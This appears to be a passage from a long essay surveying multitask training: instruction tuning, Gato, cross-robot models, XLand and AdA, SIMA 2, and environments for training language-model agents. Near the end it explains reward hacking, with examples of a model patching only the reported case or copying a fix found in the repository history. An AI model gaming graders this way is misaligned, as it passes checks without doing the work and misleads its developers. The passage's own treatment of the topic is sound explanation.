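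This seems to contradict the FLAN result that instructions matter a great deal. But Kung and Peng's models also had two worked examples in the prompt, from which they could infer the task, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters. With more training, their model did better than random guessing, reaching 52% with 200 examples per task. T0's raw score also understated its ability, since its accuracy rose from 34% to 51% when Kung and Peng restricted its answers to the permitted labels.

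In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's, or found no clear difference, 43% of the time. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

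Even training that seems unsuited to teaching instruction following can produce it. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on LIMA's answers with the questions deleted. An automatic judge preferred its replies to those of a normally tuned model 43% of the time, against 2% for the base model. A model trained only on poems won 23% of the time and could still write recipes when asked. Training only on chess games didn't help. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and added three handwritten rules, which made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. With these rules, the model won 24% of the time. Such rules can't teach a model recipes, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

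Most of the evidence from LIMA and its successors comes from judges comparing chat replies, and style can sway judges. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept declining with more data.

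This shows that 1,000 general examples aren't enough to bring out everything a model can do. It doesn't show that the missing reasoning was absent from the base model, and the word "superficial" is too vague to settle that. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a quantity they could estimate:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

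The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. A 4,358-bit program was enough for a 32-billion-parameter base model to reach 72.2% on the GSM8K school word problems. That is about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic and English.

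The same study also found a limit to what short programs could do. The best score any of its methods got from a 3-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K was 58.4%, even with programs of several gigabytes, while the fully post-trained version scored 82.8%. The model's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, so some of the gain comes from practice specific to GSM8K, but the gain reflects more than a change of format.

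According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is that instruction tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. This is probably true of most of the improvement in FLAN and T0, except perhaps on entailment. Learning to interpret unfamiliar requests is still real and very useful transfer, but it is one skill that helps with many tasks, and the held-out scores make it look like separate progress on each.

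### What became of the method

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began building training sets from requests users might actually make, instead of converting old research datasets. Instruction tuning also became one stage of a longer process. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) traces the change from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which followed supervised tuning with reinforcement learning from human preferences, to DeepSeek's R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning central. Lambert cites an estimate that puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. By contrast, FLAN's tuning run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

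Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain and then train a single final model to learn from all of them, instead of training one model on the full mixture from the start. Xiaomi introduced this recipe with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 also uses it. The specialists all start from the same instruction-tuned model, and each trains first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The tasks in the Flan experiments apparently competed for the same weights. Training the specialists separately avoids this competition between them, and the final model still ends up with many skills.

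The original experiment has become hard to repeat. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly including instruction data in pretraining. A model pretrained this way may already have been trained on a cluster of tasks that is left out of the later tuning.

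## Gato, one network for 604 tasks

Instruction tuning mixes many tasks, but they all consist of reading and writing text. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a much wider test of multitask training. This single network used the same weights to chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It learned most of its tasks reasonably well, but training on one kind of task seldom helped it much with a very different kind. Robotics researchers have since found more transfer, mostly between more similar tasks and in models that had already learned from text and images.

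### How Gato worked

Gato was a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, the same type of network as GPT-3. A transformer takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next, so DeepMind first had to turn words, pictures and movements into one kind of sequence.

DeepMind converted text into tokens numbered from 0 to 31,999, much as in a language model. Button presses were already whole numbers. DeepMind mapped continuous values, such as joint angles and motor commands, to the range from −1 to 1, divided it into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. A motor command of 0.25 falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. DeepMind cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and used a small additional network to convert each square into the same internal format as a token.

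Each time step of an Atari game takes up 22 tokens: 20 for squares of the image, one for a separator and one for the button press. Gato could process 1,024 tokens at once, or about 46 time steps of play.

Training worked as it does for a language model, except that only some of the predictions counted. For a sequence s₁, s₂ and so on, the loss was:

L = −Σ mₖ log p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Here mₖ is 1 if item k is text or an action, and 0 if it is an image or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learned to predict which button the expert pressed next, but not what the screen would look like afterwards.

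Gato imitated recordings of experts, which were mostly programs that had each mastered one task by reinforcement learning. Gato itself never received a reward, unlike the agents that DeepMind trained by trial and error across large families of games. Of the 604 tasks, 596 involved controlling something, and these supplied about 85% of the training samples. The remaining samples were text and images with captions or questions.

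The same view from a robot's camera can belong to several tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing it. DeepMind therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another recording of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of a recording, where the goal was visible. To test Gato on a control task, DeepMind prompted it with a successful demonstration, followed by the current observation. Gato then produced an action, the game or robot carried it out, and the new observation was added to the end of the sequence.

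### Results on the training tasks

DeepMind scored the control tasks on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the expert's score. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Above 50% of expert score on 44, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies), using joint readings | 30 | Above 50% on 21 |
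| Control Suite, using images | 28 | Above 50% on 18 |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | Above 80% on nearly all |
| Atari games | 51 | Average human score or better on 23, more than double it on 11 |

Gato was trained on all of these tasks, so the scores mostly show that one network can store hundreds of skills. A slightly harder test used a real robot arm and block shapes that were not in the training data. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, Gato stacked the blocks in roughly 50% of trials, against 49% for the baseline.

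DeepMind also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters. When trained on the same amount of data, the larger networks did better. DeepMind stopped at 1.2 billion because a larger network would have been too slow to control the robot in real time.

Narrower training worked better still. When DeepMind trained a network of Gato's full size on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44 games instead of 23. The experts it learned from were below the human average on the other seven, so it reached that average wherever they did. A 79-million-parameter network trained only on Meta-World succeeded 96.6% of the time. Gato may have lacked the capacity to learn so many tasks well, as DeepMind implied when it suggested that a larger Gato would do better. But the Atari network also spent all its training on Atari, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from Gato's limited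 capacity and how much from its having less Atari training.

### Where pretraining helped and where it hurt

To measure transfer, DeepMind left four tasks out of pretraining and then fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. It repeated this with 364-million-parameter networks pretrained on different parts of the data and compared them with a network that started from random weights.

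| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on the same domain only | Pretrained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Best | Helped, slightly less | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a robot arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a small margin | Helped almost as much | Hurt |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world (DeepMind Lab) | Close to the maximum score | Close to the maximum score | Helped |
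| Boxing (Atari) | Hurt | Hurt | Hurt |

Most of the benefit came from closely related tasks. Data from other domains helped a little with the cart and the robot arm, but not measurably with the apples. Text and images helped only with the apples, perhaps because DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural and the network had already learned to process photographs. The cart and robot arm tasks didn't use images.

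In the Atari game Boxing, the network with random weights learned better than every pretrained one, including the one trained on other Atari games. DeepMind suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data. If so, sharing a console and controls wasn't enough for transfer, and the pretrained networks may have had to unlearn ways of processing images that were useless here. Pretraining on more tasks therefore doesn't always help with the next one, though we can't tell from one game how often it hurts.

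Oliver Sourbut argued in a post, *Gato's Generalisation*, that four held-out tasks were too few to support claims about a general agent. He guessed that Gato learned to recognise which domain it was in and handled each domain more or less separately. Any transfer would then come from shared ways of representing the input, not from a general ability to plan. Nobody had looked inside the network to check this, but the fine-tuning results fit his guess well.

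### The argument over scale

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, responded to Gato's release with a thread declaring that "The Game is Over!" and that progress was "all about scale now". The thread, which Gary Marcus quotes in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, called for bigger models, better memory, more kinds of data, faster operation and greater safety. De Freitas thought that the basic ideas were in place and that the remaining problems were ones of engineering.

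Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought that fixing the mistakes of Gato and similar systems would require new ideas, including some from the study of human minds. Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* (2022) called Gato "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly" and compared it to a games console that can store 600 games. The article also quoted the researcher Mike Cook, who warned that Gato couldn't easily learn another ten or fifty tasks.

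*Closer to AGI?* (Loukides, 2022) asks how many tasks a machine would need to perform before it counted as general, and whether anyone could list them. This is a problem for any system that needs demonstrations of everything it does. A few thousand tasks might cover millions of others if what the system learns on one task transfers well to others, but otherwise developers have to keep adding tasks indefinitely.

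Another objection was to the comparison with random weights, because DeepMind already had the trained experts it needed to train Gato. For a new task, it could have fine-tuned the most similar expert. That would probably have taken less compute, and Gato's results showed that the most similar task helps most. One reply was that the expert may not be a reusable program. It might be a person, or a program that works only in simulation because it relies on information a real robot can't get. One network can still learn these skills by imitation.

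The critics were right about Gato itself. Its combination of many skills was impressive, but there was little sign that combining them produced much more than the skills themselves. This was not enough evidence for their pessimism about AGI, because Gato was small even for 2022, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The larger gains in transfer that de Freitas's supporters mentioned might have appeared only in bigger networks with more closely related data.

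### Pooling data from different robots

Robotics offered a better chance of transfer, since opening a drawer involves much the same movements for one arm as for another. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on data from nine kinds of robot arm and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

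Both models take camera images and a written instruction, and output the gripper's movement as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing. O'Neill and colleagues aligned these numbers only roughly across robots. The numbers might describe a position for one robot and a speed for another, so the same output could cause very different motions. The models had to infer from the images which robot they were controlling.

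According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RT-1-X beat the original method in four of five settings that had little data of their own. In settings with a lot of data, it did no better than an RT-1 trained only for the robot being tested. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size, and the much larger RT-2-X outperformed the single-robot RT-1.

On a Google robot, RT-2-X also succeeded 75.8% of the time at skills that appeared only in another robot's data, compared with 27.3% for RT-2. Removing the other robot's dataset from training lowered success to 42.8%, which ties much of the gain to that data. The extra data did not help the robot cope with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where the two models scored 61% and 62%.

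One network can also control much less similar machines. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes CrossFormer, a network trained on 900,000 recordings of 20 kinds of robot, including arms, four-legged robots and small drones. CrossFormer matched specialists designed for each robot, whereas Gato often fell short of its specialists. This is evidence that different robots can successfully share one network, but not that learning from one robot improves performance on another, which would be transfer.

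### Starting from a language model

RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model, a network first trained on text and images and then trained further to output movements. Gato instead learned text, images and control together, starting from random weights. Prior training mattered a great deal in Open X-Embodiment, where a 5-billion-parameter model without it failed completely at skills drawn from another robot's data.

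*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) applied this approach to a mixture closer to Gato's, with robot manipulation, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. Its agent picked up objects in unseen simulated scenes 83% of the time, beating a reinforcement-learning system that had direct access to the simulator's state. In the paper, agents trained by imitation alone were poor at recovering from mistakes. Gato's training would have the same weakness, since successful demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from.

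The datasets have grown quickly, from 130,000 recordings for RT-1 to 970,000 for OpenVLA, and then to about 10,000 hours for π0 and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA (*Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). LingBot-VLA kept improving on later tasks as its pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred skills between two different two-armed robots and a humanoid.

*VLAFlow* (2026) points out that published models often differ in design, data and testing all at once, so better scores alongside growing datasets don't establish that variety is the cause. Studies that change only the training data are more useful. In tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, data from other robots and other places was important for success. Web data helped with objects missing from the robot data, but had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

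The benefit seems to be largest when a task is new or has few demonstrations. *MuseVLA* (2026) tested a robot that uses extra sensors, for example to find a bag with a ringing object inside. Pretraining on a varied synthetic dataset made little overall difference on familiar tasks, but raised success on unseen ones from 27.1% to 66.7% (13 to 32 of 48 trials). More training of any kind might have improved both, so a gain mainly on unseen tasks suggests that variety mattered. The unseen tasks still combined familiar sensors with new objects and goals, so they were far from entirely new kinds of task.

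*CogACT2* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests with a robot hand. After pretraining that included videos of human hands, the model unscrewed a bottle cap in 53.3% of trials and picked up a playing card in 60.0%. Without pretraining, it failed every trial of both tasks. Pretraining raised success only from 83.3% to 86.7% on the simpler task of loading parts into a machine. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model pretrained only on one-armed robots reached 72.0% on two-armed tasks such as folding trousers, compared with 44.0% for a baseline.

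More varied training data can also hurt performance on robots, as it did in Atari boxing. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) started with the Open X-Embodiment data and added recordings from other robots, which reduced success in blind real-world tests to 73.8%. Adding simulated robots reduced it to 72.1%, though this second drop is too small to mean much by itself. The results show that developers can't assume each new dataset will help, but they aren't evidence against pooling in general, because the starting mixture already covered many robots.

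Part of the difficulty may be how the data describes movement. *LAP* (2026) trained a model to predict actions in ordinary language, so that a phrase such as "move left" means the same thing for every robot and the model can use what it has already learned about words. Without fine-tuning, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than models using earlier action formats on robots it had never been trained on. All of those robots had a single arm.

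## XLand and AdA, agents trained on generated games

Gato learned by imitation, so DeepMind needed an expert to demonstrate every task. Ten months earlier, another DeepMind team had tried to avoid this limit by having a program generate the tasks. The team's simulator, XLand, could produce too many games to list, and agents learned to play them by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations.

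### How XLand builds a task

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each task from a world, a game and co-players. The world is a walled 3D arena in which a program lays out floors and ramps at different heights and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Even a nine-by-nine arena has more than 10^16 possible layouts. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or rival back to its starting point.

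The game gives each player a goal made of simple statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the purple cube is on the red floor". A goal can join several statements with "and", offer alternatives with "or", and include negations. With about 200 statements to choose from, goals with three alternatives of three statements each give more than 10^37 two-player games. A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true, and a round has 900 steps, or two minutes of play. Hide and seek needs only two statements, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

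The agent sees the arena from its own position and receives its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It doesn't see its score during play either, so it has to tell from its view of the arena whether it has achieved its goal.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each new task before training the agent on it. The current agent played ten rounds, and a player that acted at random played another ten.

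For example, a task might count as too easy if the agent scores above 450 in any of its ten rounds, and too hard if the agent doesn't beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten. If the random player averages 5 points or more, the task takes too little skill. As the agent improves, tasks that were too hard start to meet these criteria, and tasks it has mastered drop out.

The best thresholds also change during training, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent was clearly better than another across the validation games, the system replaced the weaker agent's weights and thresholds with the stronger agent's and altered the copied thresholds slightly. Over time, the system selected tasks with stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer alternative ways to score, although nobody had programmed it to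 favour any of these.

Training ran for five generations. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore.

In an ablation based on the third generation, removing task selection cut the agent's score on its weaker games by about 65%, while removing population training cut it by about 20%. Every version trained for 20 billion steps, so training length doesn't explain the difference. In the first generation, agents with neither task selection nor the exploration reward learned nothing useful.

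### What the XLand agents learned

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation experienced 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. The tasks combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At normal speed, that much play would take around 850 years.

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 held-out tasks. The best final agent scored at least one point on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person. Some of these impossible tasks required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object.

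Scoring one point out of a possible 900 is a very low threshold, though. The second generation's best agent did so on 91% of the tasks, but its 10th-percentile score, the level it exceeded on nine tenths of the games, was 23% of the reference score. By the fifth generation, the 10th-percentile score had risen to 82% and the median was 112%. The reference score came from the best mixture of DeepMind's own trained agents, so an agent could exceed 100% by beating that mixture without playing perfectly.

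The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65% of the maximum. As a hider, it moved away from the seeker and often put a ramp between them. In capture the flag, it usually took the opponent's cube home, whereas the previous generation's agent often got lost on the way back. These games were not entirely new to the agent, because it had often trained on goals like "see the other player" while the other player pursued a different goal.

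Some behaviour was harder to explain as a combination of familiar parts. In one task, the target stood on a ledge with no ramp leading up to it, a situation the agent had never met in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task, it had to place a purple cube near both a yellow cube and a black cube without putting the yellow and black cubes near each other. It moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds, stopping to look at them, and left them alone once the arrangement was right.

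DeepMind says these behaviours often seem accidental, though they occurred consistently. Trying things until something works is a good general strategy, and training on millions of different tasks would plausibly produce it, but it is much weaker than planning. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in a row. It also walked into a chasm and got stuck, because every place in its training worlds had a way out.

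After 100 million more training steps on each of a selection of the hand-designed tasks, which took about 30 minutes, the agent's average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached 9%. The trained agent also learned to lure another player onto a particular floor, which it had never managed before. It benefited more from its earlier training than Gato did from most of its pretraining, but its old and new tasks shared the same controls, physics and objects.

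### Tasks with other players

XLand combines the multitask and multiagent routes because its games have two or three players. To look for effects of the multiagent route, Stooke and colleagues made 13 saved versions of the final agent play one another. In hide and seek, the hiders improved for a while, then the seekers did, and this cycle repeated several times. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in its hide-and-seek experiment, where the two sides trained against each other. The XLand versions had never trained against one another or played hide and seek, so they must have learned these skills in other games.

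In a version of Chicken, a game where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, the agent increasingly cooperated with copies of itself as it trained. It was more likely to dominate versions of itself with much less training.

The ablations removed task selection, population training and parts of the network, but not the co-players, so they don't show how much the co-players contributed. XLand's agents did keep adapting to one another, which Ngo thought might be needed on a hard path. But each generation met only a limited set of earlier agents, and the games gave those agents few ways to do anything unexpected.

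### AdA and learning within an episode

The XLand agents could adapt to a new task through further training, which changed their weights. DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent or AdA, was meant to adapt with its weights fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind first made XLand less predictable by adding rules that transform objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The simulator can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, which then has to experiment to find it. With these rules, XLand had more than 10^40 possible tasks.

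AdA did the meta-learning that Sutskever described. It played each task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The simulator reset the arena between trials, but the agent kept its memory until a new task began.

An invented example shows why the setup teaches an agent to learn. Suppose one of three pairs of objects produces the target, and each trial allows time to test only one pair. Over six trials, an agent that picks a pair at random each time succeeds twice on average. An agent that remembers its failures finds the right pair by the third trial at the latest and then repeats it, so it succeeds five times on average. Reinforcement learning across many such tasks favours the second agent's behaviour without a programmed rule for experimenting. In tests, AdA typically explored, found a solution and then refined it in later trials.

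DeepMind again selected tasks automatically and tried two methods. The first resembled XLand's filter, except that the comparison player did nothing. The second kept an archive of tasks on which the agent had high regret, meaning a large gap between its score and the best possible score. Since nobody knows the best possible score, DeepMind estimated regret from signals such as the agent's own prediction errors. It based the estimate on only the final trial of each task, because the agent can learn more from a task it still struggles with after practice than from one that is only unfamiliar. Both methods strongly improved the agent's performance and reduced the experience it needed.

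The type of memory also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into one running summary, couldn't adapt in these tasks. A transformer that could look back at earlier moments did best. Performance also rose with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the richness of the training tasks. DeepMind trained models of more than 500 million parameters, the largest it knew of trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. To help large networks through the early stages of training, it had them imitate a smaller trained agent for the first four billion steps.

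DeepMind compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that were new to the agent, and found that it adapted on about the same timescale as trained human players. This test is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than anything Gato did, because it measures improvement on a new problem over a few minutes. But the result doesn't make AdA as efficient a learner as a person, because AdA had spent billions of steps in XLand, while the human players relied mostly on what they had learned elsewhere.

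AdA's tasks have hidden rules, which makes them a little like the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the player also has to find out how the game works. Language models mastered those games in 2026, so this kind of quick learning doesn't require training from scratch on generated worlds.

### The argument for open-ended training

The theory behind XLand and AdA comes from an earlier paper, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). Clune contrasted the "manual AI approach", in which researchers work out the components of intelligence and put them together, with an AI-generating algorithm that learns to produce general AI by itself. Such an algorithm would need to discover network architectures, discover learning algorithms, and generate the environments to learn in. Clune's main precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. He thought that either approach might succeed first and that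 both deserved work.

XLand is mainly an attempt to generate environments. AdA adds a learned learning algorithm, since it acquired its way of experimenting through training. DeepMind still designed both networks and the space of possible games by hand, so neither project is close to a full AI-generating algorithm. The appeal to evolution also has a weakness, which Ngo pointed out, because people would observe a successful evolutionary history in their own past no matter how rare such histories are.

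*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim stated in its title. It defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Novelty means that later products are increasingly hard to predict from what the observer had seen by a given point. Learnability means that seeing more products makes later ones easier to predict. A random number generator isn't learnable, because studying its output doesn't help anyone predict the next number. A program that prints the same proof forever isn't novel. Human science is both novel and learnable, since its discoveries surprise people and people can learn from them.

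Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must have this property, and they expect it to come from open-ended systems built on foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as GPT and Gemini. A superhuman system would plausibly have to keep making discoveries that are new to people, but it doesn't follow that developers must train it on an endless supply of generated tasks. The AI proofs of 2026 were new to mathematicians, who could learn from them, and they came from models first trained on human text.

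### Generality inside one simulator

An agent could solve every task that XLand can generate and still be unable to do anything else. DeepMind was careful to call its agents "generally capable within this task space". The number of possible games makes that space sound broader than it is, because many of the games differ only in the colour of an object or the order of a few conditions, and the physics and controls hardly change. The developers also wrote the generator, so they knew what sort of task the test would contain, which is the situation Chollet warned about.

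The agent's inputs also limit it. It accepts goals only in XLand's formal language of objects, floors and players, and it never learned any words, so it could not understand or carry out a request to summarise a letter. The chasm that trapped it is a small example of the same problem, since a slight extension of the simulator broke an assumption that had held throughout training.

The same training method might still produce broader agents in a richer simulator, and developers have since applied the idea of generated tasks to language-model agents that do coding and office work. In a post about Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) described the shortage of rich and varied environments as the traditional bottleneck for general embodied agents, which act through a body in a real or simulated world. Richer environments solve only part of the problem, though, if the agent begins each time with no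 knowledge of anything outside them.

### SIMA 2 and Genie

Google DeepMind's later agent, SIMA 2, gets that knowledge from a language model. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a small Gemini model that DeepMind trained further on gameplay. The agent plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing seven commercial games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research simulators. DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically. SIMA 2 is therefore closer to the robot models built on language models than to XLand's agents, which were trained from scratch.

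SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the training environments and came close to experienced human players. Two games held out of training are a better test of breadth. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. In the Viking survival game ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. People who had played other video games but not these two succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% at a sample of the ASKA tasks. DeepMind thought SIMA 2 was approaching that level.

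DeepMind counted only first attempts because people learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. This makes the starting point fair, but it leaves out the ability to improve with practice, which AdA was designed to have. A comparison after an hour of play might give quite different results.

Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 1 had the opposite problem, since it had practised with a keyboard and mouse but understood only the vocabulary in its gameplay data. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay data was all in English. The two agents also differed in their training methods and data, so their scores don't isolate Gemini's contribution. In Minecraft, some of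 that contribution must have been knowledge of the game itself, which people have written about at length. ASKA is a cleaner test because it came out only in 2024.

Training on games showed little sign of improving SIMA 2's general reasoning. Afterward, its scores were 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model's on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science. DeepMind considers these losses modest, and they are small for a model that has learned such a different skill. But if practice in many virtual worlds strengthened general reasoning, one would hope to see at least one of these scores rise.

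DeepMind also put SIMA 2 into worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a text description and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic streets and landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. This is encouraging, but DeepMind gave only examples and no success rate, and walking to a visible landmark is one of the easier tasks in a new world.

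In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, NYU professor Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on several games hadn't succeeded. He was open-minded about its use in robotics, and said "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

SIMA 2 can also practise without new human data. One Gemini model proposes a task that should be achievable from the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The first model serves the same purpose as XLand's task filter, but has some knowledge of which tasks are sensible. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, repeated rounds of this training raised SIMA 2's scores above the success threshold of 50 on every task, and sometimes above human players' scores. Gemini also provided these scores, so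 some of the gain may have come from learning what Gemini rewards. DeepMind had checked the scoring against human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the same process worked in newly created Genie worlds.

A learned simulator of a game can be accurate enough to train an agent that succeeds in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recordings and trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It used a hundredth of the data of an earlier OpenAI agent. Dreamer 4 learned only one game, so its success doesn't show that training in many learned simulators produces general capability.

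Genie 3 could keep a world going for only a few minutes, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model couldn't yet simulate several independent agents well in a shared world. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its successor in *Genie 4* on 27 October. The new model adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion, and lets Gemini models steer the simulation. More natural-looking people would make the worlds richer, but they don't replace XLand's co-players, which had their own goals and improved from one generation to the next.

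## Language-model agents trained in thousands of environments

A language model starts with the broad knowledge that XLand's agents lacked, so developers can train it on ordinary work, such as repairing software, planning trips or filling in spreadsheets. Since o1, they have moved from problems with a single checkable answer towards longer tasks in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. This is multitask training by reinforcement learning, and its value as a route to general capability depends on whether training in thousands of environments improves performance on tasks outside them.

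### The parts of an environment

For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is usually a program or another language model that scores the result. For example, the environment might be a copy of Excel containing raw sales data, which the model operates with clicks and keystrokes. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference table. A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

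Software repair works in much the same way. In an invented example, a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A user complains that it accepts 29 February 1900, which is invalid because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The starting state is a folder containing the faulty code, and the prompt is the user's complaint. The model can read files, edit them and run commands, so it might search for the leap-year function, reproduce the error, change a line and run the program again. When it stops, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass.

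Suppose the hidden tests check 1900 and a few ordinary years, and the model makes eight attempts. One adds the century rule, three add an exception for 1900 alone, and four fail. DeepSeek's recent training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The average here is 0.5, so each passing attempt gets +0.5, and the 1900 exception gets three times as much total reinforcement as the century rule. The model learns to patch whatever case the user mentioned. If the tests also check 2100, only the attempt with the century rule passes. It gets +0.875, and the other seven get −0.125 each.

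A model can also pass perfect tests without doing what the task was meant to require, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the folder includes the project's later history, the model may find the programmers' own fix and copy it, so it practices looking up answers instead of debugging. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for loopholes.

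### How DeepSeek built its environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a developer makes environments in bulk. For software repair, DeepSeek searched millions of pairs from GitHub, a code-sharing site, each consisting of a reported problem and the change that resolved it. An AI agent installed the software and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted the environment only if the programmers' change made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. This produced tens of thousands of environments in languages such as Python, Java and C++.

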